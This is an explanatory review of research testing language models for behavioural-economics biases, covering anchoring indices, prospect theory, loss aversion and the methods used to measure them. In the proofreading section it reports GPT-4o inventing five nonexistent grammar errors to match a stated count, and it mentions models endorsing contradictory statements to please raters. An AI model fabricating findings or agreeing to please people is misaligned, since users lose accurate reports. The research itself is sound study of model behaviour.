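# Behavioural-economics biases in large language models: anchoring, loss aversion, fairness, and whether the irrationality is human-like

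## What counts as a bias, and how is a language model tested for one?

Behavioural economics studies how people actually choose and compares this with how a perfectly consistent person would choose. Its best-known experiments go back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. From the 1970s on, they wrote short problems about gambles, taxis and hospitals, and showed that most people get them wrong in the same direction. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, work by continuing text. Since 2022 researchers have given these problems to language models, which often answer as people do.

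Why language models give the same biased answers as people is an open question. A model may contain some process that works like the human one. Or it may have learned the human answers from its training text without having any such process. The two explanations can predict the same results on every classic experiment but different behaviour when a model haggles over a price in a situation nobody has written about.

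The tests have become very large. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases, collected over 2.8 million responses, and found behaviour consistent with the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. Such figures mean little unless the reader knows what standard the testers compared the answers with and how they scored them.

### Two standards of rationality

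A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of rationality in judgments or choices. Economists mostly judge preferences against expected utility and beliefs against Bayes' rule, and *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) presents both standards together.

In expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, a rational chooser multiplies the value (the "utility") of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the largest sum. Suppose the choice is between an even chance of $1,000 and a sure $400. Someone who values every dollar equally scores the gamble at 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 and the sure sum at 400, and takes the gamble. Someone who values each extra dollar less, with a utility equal to, say, the square root of the amount, scores the gamble at 0.5 × 31.6 = 15.8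 and the sure sum at 20, and takes the $400. Both are rational, because the theory allows caution and rules out inconsistency, so caution alone is not a bias.

Bini and colleagues test language models with a pair of problems that Kahneman and Tversky gave to people in 1979. In the first, people imagine that they have received $1,000 and choose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of winning another $1,000. Most take the sure gain. In the second, they imagine that they have received $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most gamble. But in both problems the sure option leaves them with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000 at even odds. Anyone who prefers a sure $1,500 to that gamble should prefer it in both problems.

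Bayes' rule describes how a person should update a belief after seeing evidence. Another classic problem concerns a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to an accident reports a blue cab, and such witnesses get the colour right 80% of the time. Out of 100 accidents, 15 would involve a blue cab, and the witness would correctly report "blue" in 12 of them. The other 85 would involve a green cab, and the witness would wrongly report "blue" in 17. So a report of a blue cab is right in 12 cases out of 29, or about 41%. Many people answer 80% because they forget how rare blue cabs are.

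The gamble problems show a preference bias, which affects what people choose when they are given the odds, and the cab problem shows a belief bias, which affects what they judge likely.

A handful of effects recur in studies of language models. Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently, as in the $1,000 and $2,000 problems. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Its measure, lambda, is the weight of the loss divided by the weight of the gain, so a lambda of 1 means no loss aversion. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent that cannot be recovered. Fairness in sharing is people's willingness to give money to strangers, and to reject a share they find insulting even though this leaves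 them with nothing.

Some of these are not obviously mistakes. Giving money away is consistent with expected utility theory if the giver cares how the other person fares. In *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026) criticise language-model research for often confusing cognitive effects with biases and overlooking the possibility that an effect serves a purpose. Their criticism is especially persuasive for anchoring, because a number in a question is sometimes a useful hint.

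### How a language model comes to an answer

Developers first train a network on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on hundreds of billions of words from books and the internet. This first stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well follow a question with more questions.

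Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, in which the network learns from examples of requests with suitable replies, and training on human ratings, which rewards replies that raters prefer. A reasoning model is trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Any of these stages could add or remove a bias. Raters tend to like agreement, for instance, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) cites models that endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

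*Language models and psychological sciences* explains that the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word. The program then draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) likens this loop to rolling dice.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token. A tester can ask once at temperature 0, ask many times at a higher temperature and count the answers, or read the probabilities directly if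 the developer allows it.

Running the same prompt many times estimates how likely one model is to give each answer to that wording. Suppose a model takes the sure $500 in 600 runs out of 1,000. A researcher who counted the runs as people would report 60%, give or take 3 percentage points. But every run comes from the same parameters and the same prompt, so the margin applies only to this model and this wording. With 10,000 runs the margin would shrink to 1 point, but the researcher would learn nothing more about a different wording, a different model or the human population. Lin counts treating repeated runs as separate participants among the standard statistical errors of the field. The same problem arises in survey research, where some firms would like to replace respondents with a model. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) points out that too many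 simulated answers produce a narrow interval around the model's answer that misses the human one.

A small change of wording can affect a model's answers far more than random variation between runs does. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas, in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that earlier researchers had reported for GPT models. Testing a model on even fifty different scenarios is therefore more informative than running one scenario a thousand times.

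### From an experiment to a score

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote a pair of test templates for each of 30 biases. They had GPT-4o fill in the gaps with details from 200 management scenarios, five times per scenario, which produced 30,000 test cases. One template in each pair is the control. The other, the treatment, is almost identical but contains the element that should trigger the bias.

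In one example of the anchoring item, the model plays a marketing manager who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The control version asks, "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" and offers eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version is the same except that it first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" (The 74 comes from *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), which reuses the benchmark; the anchor differs from one test case to the next.) The model answers the two versions in separate runs, so the first answer cannot influence the second.

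In its simplest form the bias score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger of them:

score = (treatment answer − control answer) / larger answer

If the model allocates 50% in the control and 70% in the treatment, the score is 20/70, or about 0.29. Scores range from −1 to 1, and the testers set the signs so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction the bias predicts. Zero means no shift, and a negative score means a shift the other way. For example, on status quo bias, the human preference for leaving things as they are, the 20 models of 2024 leaned towards change on average.

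Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in half of the tests, because models tend to favour options by their position in a list. They let each model reason freely before choosing, then used a second prompt to extract the choice. They also scored a program that picked options at random. Its average score on every bias was about 0, as expected, but the average absolute value of its scores was 0.54, higher than that of any real model. Random choices often produce large scores, so only a signed average over many items, not a single large score, is evidence of bias.

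The score also has weaknesses. A shift of 20 points counts as 0.67 when it runs from 10% to 30% but as 0.25 when it runs from 60% to 80%, and the simple formula doesn't account for how far away the anchor was. More seriously, nothing in the prompt marks the 74% as arbitrary. In a real office, a colleague who asks whether you plan to spend more than 74% has probably heard that figure somewhere, so moving towards it might be sensible.

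Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Psychology* that tests of this kind depend on the control, which has to exclude other explanations of the behaviour. *CogBias* (2026) uses a different control for anchoring. It compares the model's estimate of how common a disease is after a question with a high number ("Is it more or less than 80%?") with its estimate after a question with a low number. Both versions include an extra question, so the presence of a question alone cannot explain the gap between the estimates. However, the model might still be taking the number as a hint.

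### Rational, human-like, or neither

A model can be irrational in a way that most people are not, so Bini and colleagues sort answers into three kinds: rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people give), and neither. In the $1,000 and $2,000 problems, it is rational to take the sure option both times or to gamble both times. The human-like pattern is to take the sure gain and then gamble on the loss. A model that gambles on the gain and then accepts the sure loss is as inconsistent as people are, but in the opposite direction, so its answers are neither rational nor human-like.

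Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, measured how often the third kind occurs. They gave twelve reasoning tasks to seven models, all long since replaced, and repeated each task ten times. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake in 21.7% of its answers, more than any other model tested, but it made some other mistake in 44.1%. For GPT-4 the figures were 4.2% and 15%. Many of these other mistakes were faulty arithmetic or illogical steps, and in some answers the reasoning was correct but the stated conclusion was wrong. The same model also sometimes solved a task in one run and failed it in the next.

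The format of a question can hide whether a model's errors resemble human ones. If a problem offers only the correct answer and the wrong answer people usually pick, every error looks human, and a program choosing at random would show the human bias half the time.

### The first tests, on GPT-3

Binz and Schulz (2023), who did the most to start the practice, addressed that difficulty in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. They treated the model as a participant in a psychology experiment, and where a problem had only two options, they added a third that was neither correct nor one that people would plausibly choose. They posted a first version of the paper in June 2022 and published it in the journal PNAS in February 2023. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, credit it with propelling the use of psychological tests on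 language models, though others were moving in the same direction, including the economist John Horton, who proposed using the models as simulated economic agents.

GPT-3 answered six of twelve classic problems correctly and made the usual human mistake on the other six. It got the cab problem about right but failed the "Linda problem", which describes an outspoken, politically active woman. She seems more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but this is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

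Then Binz and Schulz altered the problems slightly, and GPT-3's answers stopped resembling people's. When asked the probability that the cab in an accident was black, in a city where all cabs are green or blue, GPT-3 answered 20%. In a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, listing the same cards in a different order changed its answer from correct to wrong. The original problems are famous, so they may have been in GPT-3's training text.

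For that reason they also ran new experiments generated by a program, and they repeated Kahneman and Tversky's paired gambles using the model's choice probabilities. GPT-3 showed three of the six human biases tested in those gambles. It was sensitive to framing, overvalued certainty, and gave more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than to the difference between 41% and 42%. It did not switch from caution over gains to risk-taking over losses as people do, its choices did not depend on how a gamble was split into stages, and it did not treat the difference between $10 and $20 as bigger than the difference between $110 and $120.

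## Do irrelevant numbers pull a model's estimates?

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman used an obviously irrelevant number from a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Each participant watched it spin, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

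In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced a measure of how strong such a pull is, the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human figure at about 0.4 to 0.6, so the wheel experiment, the most famous in the field, found a rather mild effect.

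The index depends on the choice of anchors. If the wheel had stopped at 10 and 100 and people had given the same estimates, the index would have dropped to 20/90, or 0.22. The index also doesn't measure accuracy, since both groups could be far from the truth or one of them could be exactly right.

### How strongly models follow an anchor

Huang and colleagues put 100 questions to eleven models. Sixty follow the 1974 pattern. In one, the model first says whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the number. The first exchange stays in the conversation, so the anchor is still in the model's input when it makes its estimate. The other forty questions have no comparison step, only an unrelated statement before the question. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question about how many kilograms a pelican weighs.

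They ran each version of each question 100 times. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the high and low groups differed by a statistically significant amount. For the unrelated numbers, they compared answers with and without the extra statement, and required both a significant difference and an average change of more than 20%.

By this count, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22.0% for Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model from 2025, to 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model from 2024. For GPT-4o, also from 2024, it was 27.3%. The stronger models were much more sensitive to comparison questions, which propose the number as a possible answer, than to stray numbers, which are unrelated to the question. GPT-4o was anchored in 37% of cases with a comparison question and 13% with a stray number, and Qwen3-235B in 33% and 5%.

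The scoring ignores direction, though, so an answer that moves away from 114 counts as much as one that moves towards it. This flaw probably inflates the figures for the weakest models, because inconsistent answers alone can produce a large average change, as they did for the random program of Malberg and colleagues. The significance test removes only some of this noise. The two smallest models were more affected by stray numbers than by comparison questions (61% against 50% for Qwen2.5-0.5B), which looks more like instability than anchoring.

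Simple remedies did not reduce anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. When Huang and colleagues told it to think carefully, the share of questions on which it showed anchoring went from 34.7% to 36.8%. Giving it relevant background knowledge raised the share to 50.5%. The best remedy was to make the model set out a standard for its answer and then rethink, which lowered the share to 24.7%. The same procedure had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

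Sampled answers can hide small shifts, because a higher number can become more probable without appearing often. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) therefore computed the probability that each of six small base models, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemma-2B (2024), assigned to every answer from "0%" to "100%". Weighting each answer by its probability gives the model's average estimate. The questions resembled the 1974 one but asked about other groups of countries, such as Asian or French-speaking members of the United Nations, because the models' training data may have included text about the African version.

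With anchors of 10 and 65, the high anchor typically raised the average estimate by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 points for people in the 1974 study. Dividing the 7-point rise by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an index of about 0.13. The comparison is loose, as Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges, because the human figure comes from one question and the model figure from five. Individual models also varied a lot. Llama-2-7B's estimates moved strongly towards the anchor on some questions and away from it on others. Other pairs of anchors, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90, mostly shifted estimates in the same direction.

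Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much of the effect came from the number itself. Each prompt had four parts: a scene ("The spinner stopped at"), a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. There are eight ways to include or leave out the other three parts. For each of the eight, the program calculated how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability of a given answer, and then it averaged the eight changes:

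contribution of anchor = 1/8 × sum of [log P(answer, with anchor) − log P(answer, without anchor)]

This average is called a Banzhaf value, after John Banzhaf, who used it in 1965 to analyse voting power. For Gemma-2B and Phi-2, the high anchor usually contributed more than the low one, and the estimates were higher too. For GPT-Neo-125M, estimates were usually higher with the high anchor, but it contributed less than the low one.

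That disagreement is hard to interpret because the final figure averages the contributions over all 101 possible answers, so it mainly reflects whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely. An anchor could move a lot of probability from the answer 20% to the answer 50% without changing this average. The shift in the estimates is better evidence of anchoring, and the attribution adds little to it.

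### Confidence matters more than accuracy

*Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) tested whether models resist anchors on questions they can answer correctly. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which looks for the circuits behind anchoring, the study found that a model can resist an anchor when it is confidently wrong, but a model with low confidence remains susceptible even when it is accurate.

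Confidence here means how strongly the model's probabilities favour its current answer. Suppose one model puts 95% of its probability on the wrong year for a battle, while another spreads its probability over twenty years, with the correct one slightly ahead. The second model gets the question right, but an anchor would change its answer by shifting its probabilities only slightly, whereas changing the first model's answer would take a very large shift.

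Huang and colleagues chose questions whose answers the models did not know. This is a sensible way to find anchoring if it exists, but it means their figures of 22% to 60.5% describe how models behave when they are guessing. The figures would presumably be lower for well-known facts, where a model's probabilities are usually concentrated on one answer.

### Prices and grades

A seller who asks for more than they expect to get is using an anchor. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from an online marketplace, giving each side a target price. They ran each item twice under each of three conditions. In the first, the seller had no special instructions. In the second, they told the seller to open above its target price but didn't specify how far above. In the third, they also told the buyer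 about the tactic.

The table shows the average deal price from their results, converted to a scale where 0% is the buyer's target price and 100% is the seller's. In the first four rows, the same model played both sides. In the last two, reasoning models bought from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 respectively.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
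| GPT-4 (2024) | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | 69% | 97% | 83% |
| o1 (2024) | 55% | 83% | 69% |
| QwQ 32B (2025) | 50% | 67% | 49% |

The high opening price worked on every buyer, and GPT-4o paid almost exactly the seller's target price. In one negotiation over an apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. The ordinary seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, while the seller using the high opening price started at $2,750 and settled for $2,450.

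Afterwards the models filled in a questionnaire about their satisfaction with the deal, and the GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers gave slightly higher ratings when they had paid more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyer treats the larger concession from the opening price as a success. People's satisfaction with a negotiation can also fail to match what they gained from it. The researchers also gave each agent a randomly chosen personality and found no significant link between personality and susceptibility to anchoring.

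Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but the table supports this only in part. The high opening offer raised QwQ's price much less than that of Qwen2.5, the model it was built from, and did not raise it at all when QwQ was warned about the tactic. OpenAI's o1 paid less than GPT-4o in every condition. But without a warning, the high opening offer raised o1's price by 28 points, compared with 26 for GPT-4o, and o1 resisted the tactic better than GPT-4o only when warned.

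It is also unclear how much of this is anchoring. The instruction to open high may have made the seller tougher throughout the negotiation, and a tougher seller gets a better price from any buyer. A cleaner test would keep the seller's later offers the same and change only the first one.

Grading gives the experimenter more control, because the work being graded can stay the same. Companies increasingly use language models to score the output of other models, often over several rounds of revision, and the score from an earlier round may remain in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether that earlier score influences the next one. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, it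 also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random from below the pass mark.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the extra information. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) dropped by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points, although the texts were identical. Scores from GPT-4.1 (2025) dropped by 0.41 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change.

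Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested real messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had supplied the correct labels. An older model had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when given the message alone, but only 11.3% when also given the wrong label. They also attached a wrong label to each of 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label for about 10% of the messages it had labelled correctly when given the message alone.

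Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier label prevented the loss of accuracy on those 219 messages. The same warning didn't help when the model had to score a text from 0 to 5. The drop was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to analyse the text step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving the old score out of the prompt is the reliable fix.

### When the anchor might be information

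It may have been reasonable for the models to lower their scores, since the prompt presented the earlier score as genuine. A second marker who knew that a colleague had failed an essay might reasonably look harder for faults, and averaging two independent opinions often gives a better estimate than either alone. But while lowering the score can be a sensible way to estimate quality, it doesn't give the company the independent second opinion it wanted.

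The detailed results give some support to the idea that the models were reacting to news of a failure rather than to a number. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision, and 4.36 when it also included an attempt number and an earlier score. It made almost no difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, although ordinary anchoring should lower the average more after a 1.0. However, on a summarisation task the same model's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, as anchoring predicts. Kapetanovic and colleagues never tried an irrelevant number in the same position, so they can't separate the two explanations.

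Models may also move toward a number because they are obeying it. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 passages containing grammatical errors and told them exactly how many errors each passage had. The stated number was sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low. Between these two versions, which were 4 errors apart, the counts from two GPT and two Claude models moved by 3.3 to 3.7 errors. Treated as an anchoring index, that is 0.82 to 0.94, far above the human range. The counts from two Gemini models moved by about 0.2 errors or less.

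The models' ability to find the errors improved far less than their counts did. With no number in the prompt, GPT-5.4 (2026) reported about seven errors too many per passage. When it was given the true number, its count became almost perfect, but its score for identifying the errors stayed at about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o was given the false number six for a passage with four errors, it listed one real error and made up five more, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

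This behaviour would be a flaw in a proofreader, but it isn't clearly anchoring, because the prompt stated the number as a fact and told the model to find that many errors. Yang notes that the experiment can't distinguish anchoring from following instructions or copying the number.

The most direct way to test the objection is to keep the number the same and change its stated source. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with 50 factual questions, 30 of them from Huang and colleagues' set. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5, so a true answer of 600 gave anchors of 900 and 400. One version of the prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and another as coming from a reliable reference source.

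A sensible model that doesn't know the answer should ignore the first and move towards the second. Jhang measured both effects with a version of the anchoring index based on logarithms, which suits quantities of very different sizes:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The models differed in how they responded to the two descriptions. When the number was described as random, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both from 2026, had small average indices. The index for gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from 2025, was 0.039, so its estimates were only about 3% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model that Jhang ran with its reasoning switched off, had an index of 0.946. Its estimates more than doubled, almost as if it had copied the random number.

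So the objection fails for Qwen3-8B, whose estimates followed numbers that the prompt had labelled as irrelevant. It is much more plausible for the stronger models. Their estimates barely moved in response to a random number, while those of similarly strong models moved a long way in the grading and proofreading experiments, where the prompt presented the number as genuine. This comparison needs some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of Jhang's preliminary questions correctly, and any anchor should have little effect on a model that can already answer the question.

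Averaging several estimates from the same person can be more accurate than taking one, so Jhang also tested whether a similar method would reduce anchoring in models. Each model gave five estimates with weights, and a program took the weighted average. This cut the index from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b, widening the gap between that model's high and low estimates from about 3% to about 17%. Both results are descriptive averages rather than confirmed effects. The procedure can do little to improve a model that is almost immune to an anchor, and because all five estimates are part of the same response, an early one can influence the rest.

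The remedy did no better in other tests. Jhang preregistered 45 tests of anchoring and three other types of bias, and only one found an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful. That effect was harmful. After learning that an event had happened, gpt-oss-120b gave it a probability about 11 points further from 100% when it had to produce five estimates. In a follow-up with four models, including Qwen3-8B, on problems like the one about the cabs, a single direct answer was off by an average of 5 percentage points, and five weighted estimates were off by 10.5. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic first reduced the error to 0.8 points.

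## Do models treat risks, losses and wording as people do?

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, is still the best-known account of how people's choices depart from expected utility when they know the odds. Many studies of risky choice in language models test for the same departures or fit the theory's formulas to the models' answers.

### Prospect theory and the paired problem

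In expected utility theory, people care about how much they end up with. In prospect theory, they care about gains and losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now. The value of gaining or losing an amount x is:

value of a gain = x^α

value of a loss = −λ × x^α

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and lambda (λ), the measure of loss aversion, at 2.25. Because α is below 1, the curve flattens as amounts grow, so losing a second $500 hurts less than losing the first.

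People also distort probabilities. The 1992 version of the theory replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

weight = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 0.61, as they estimated, people treat a 1% chance of a gain as if it were about 5.5% and a 99% chance as if it were about 91%. This would explain why people buy lottery tickets and pay a lot to make a near-certain gain certain.

The paired problems with $1,000 and $2,000 show why Kahneman and Tversky wanted a new theory. In their experiment, 84% of people took the sure gain of $500, but 69% gambled to avoid the sure loss of $500. If u is the utility of the final sum, these choices mean:

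u(1,500) > ½ u(1,000) + ½ u(2,000)

½ u(1,000) + ½ u(2,000) > u(1,500)

No utility function can satisfy both lines, however cautious or reckless the person is.

Prospect theory allows both choices. With α at 0.88, a gain of $500 has a value of 237 and a gain of $1,000 has a value of 437. A 50% chance of $1,000 therefore has a value of 218, which is less than that of the sure $500. For losses, multiplying the same values by −2.25 gives −534 for the sure loss and −491 for the gamble, so the gamble has the higher value.

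Lambda multiplies both options in the loss problem, so changing it to any other positive value would leave the choice the same. A model can therefore switch from caution to risk-taking, as people do, without being loss averse. GPT-3 didn't switch, but it could still have been loss averse.

### Measuring loss aversion with coin flips

Measuring λ requires gambles that contain both a gain and a loss. Suppose a person can win G dollars or lose L dollars on a coin flip. For small stakes the curvature of the value function hardly matters, so the person should accept when G is greater than λ × L. Someone who will risk $10 only for a chance to win at least $20 has a λ of 2.

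Real choices are less tidy, so Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fit a curve to many accepted and rejected flips:

probability of accepting = σ(b0 + bG × G + bL × L)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Lambda is −bL / bG, which is how much a dollar of loss lowers acceptance relative to how much a dollar of gain raises it. The constant b0 measures a general reluctance or eagerness to gamble, which is easily confused with loss aversion. For example, someone who weighs gains and losses equally but wants an extra $10 before gambling will demand $20 to risk $10, and so will someone with a lambda of 2 and no general reluctance. But to risk $50, the first person needs $60 and the second needs $100.

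Researchers disagree about how loss averse people are. A meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues puts the average lambda at 1.96. Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed the evidence and found only 1.07 for symmetric lotteries, in which the gains and losses on offer match in size. Many experiments have instead offered gains up to twice as large as the losses, with maximums of, say, $40 and $20. A participant who simply accepts the better half of these gambles will appear to have a lambda of 2. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), language models accepted far more gambles when shown Yechiam and Zeif's paper than when shown Brown's.

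Models mostly have a lambda near 1. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine assistants choices between a sure amount and a coin flip, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. The fitted lambdas ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Lambda was between 1.07 and 1.28 for kimi-k2.5 (2026), depending on how much of the other material the model could see, and between 1.005 and 1.04 for gpt-5-nano (2025). Tak and colleagues likewise found little loss aversion in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from 2025. These models are much less loss averse than people if the right human figure is 1.96, but about the same if it is 1.07, in which case the test provides little evidence about whether models are human-like.

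However, most of Marks and Vollberg's models usually chose the sure amount over a coin flip with the same expected value, so they were not indifferent to risk.

They also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. People rate gains and losses in this task about equally. Eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini-3-flash (2025) rated small gains about four times as intensely as small losses. But when gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5 could see all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts, and most of the extra intensity for gains disappeared or reversed. The ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the amounts of money did. So a model's rating of how a loss would feel is poor evidence of how much the loss affects its choices.

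### What fear does to lambda

Fear tends to make people more cautious and more sensitive to losses. Tak and colleagues tried to induce fear in Qwen3-4B by putting a frightening story or a fearful character in the prompt. They also tried adding a pattern associated with fear to the network's internal activity while it ran.

The fearful prompt made the model reject every coin flip. Psychologists would expect fear to push choices in this direction, but people who are mildly afraid still accept very good bets. Rejecting every flip also made lambda impossible to estimate, because a model that rejects a flip to win $30 or lose $10 could have a lambda of 3.1 or 300. Tak and colleagues had to draw a stand-in line just above the best gamble the model had refused, so any lambda for such a model depends on which gambles the experimenter offered.

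Changing the internal activity had a milder effect. The model now required an extra gain to accept any gamble with a loss, which changed b0 more than lambda. In separate choices between a lottery and a sure gain, the model still gambled more as the lottery improved, as a frightened person would. These effects were more realistic but less reliable than the prompts' effects.

After the fearful prompt, the model's written reasoning was typically calm: the user wanted it to show fear, so it should avoid gambles. This is closer to following an instruction than to being overcome by emotion, which may help explain the difference.

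### When a fitted lambda means anything

A program can always fit prospect theory to a set of choices and print a lambda, even when the choices contain no information about it. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, ran into this problem because their gambles involved either only gains or only losses. They used a standard formula for noisy choice:

probability of choosing A = σ(β × [value of A − value of B])

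β measures how consistently the chooser takes the better option. When it is high, the chooser nearly always does so, and when it is close to 0, the choices are nearly random. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the whole difference in value, so the formula contains only the product β × λ. A λ of 2 with a β of 1 then predicts exactly the same choices as a λ of 1 with a β of 2, and no number of extra loss-only trials can distinguish strong loss aversion from high consistency. Adding gambles with only gains doesn't help if people or models choose less consistently between losses than between gains.

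For several reasoning models, the standard version of the formula gave a fitted lambda of 1,000, the highest value the program allowed. Ge and colleagues therefore preferred a version with separate decisiveness for gains and losses, and suggested the ratio of the two as a rough substitute for lambda. For their human participants, decisiveness was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, the lowest value allowed. People's choices between losses were probably too inconsistent for the formula to explain. Taken as a measure of loss aversion, the ratio would instead mean that people hardly care about losses.

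The other parameters were no more reliable. In the preferred version, people and GPT-5.1 (2025) chose very differently, yet both had a curvature of 0.87 and their probability weighting was almost the same (0.79 and 0.81). In the standard version, the human curvature was 0.04.

Being able to see a language model's internal scores does not solve this problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the scores a model assigns to the answers "A" and "B" behave mathematically like the utilities in an economist's model of noisy choice, with temperature setting the amount of noise. For an open model, a researcher can read the scores directly instead of estimating them from hundreds of choices. But the scores equal the underlying values multiplied by an unknown scale, and when only losses are on offer, the researcher still can't separate that scale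 from lambda.

A fitted lambda is informative if the gambles mix gains and losses, if some are good enough to accept and others bad enough to refuse, and if the model's choices respond to the amounts. Marks and Vollberg's results are credible for the five models that almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. They mean much less for gpt-4o-mini (2024), which took the gamble 54% of the time when its expected value was below the sure amount.

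### Stated odds and past outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. Ge and colleagues tested for this difference in 20 language models and 360 people. Some prompts stated the odds, for example a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing, while others listed 20 or 100 past outcomes. The researchers compared the choices with those of a hypothetical chooser who always picks the option with the higher expected payoff.

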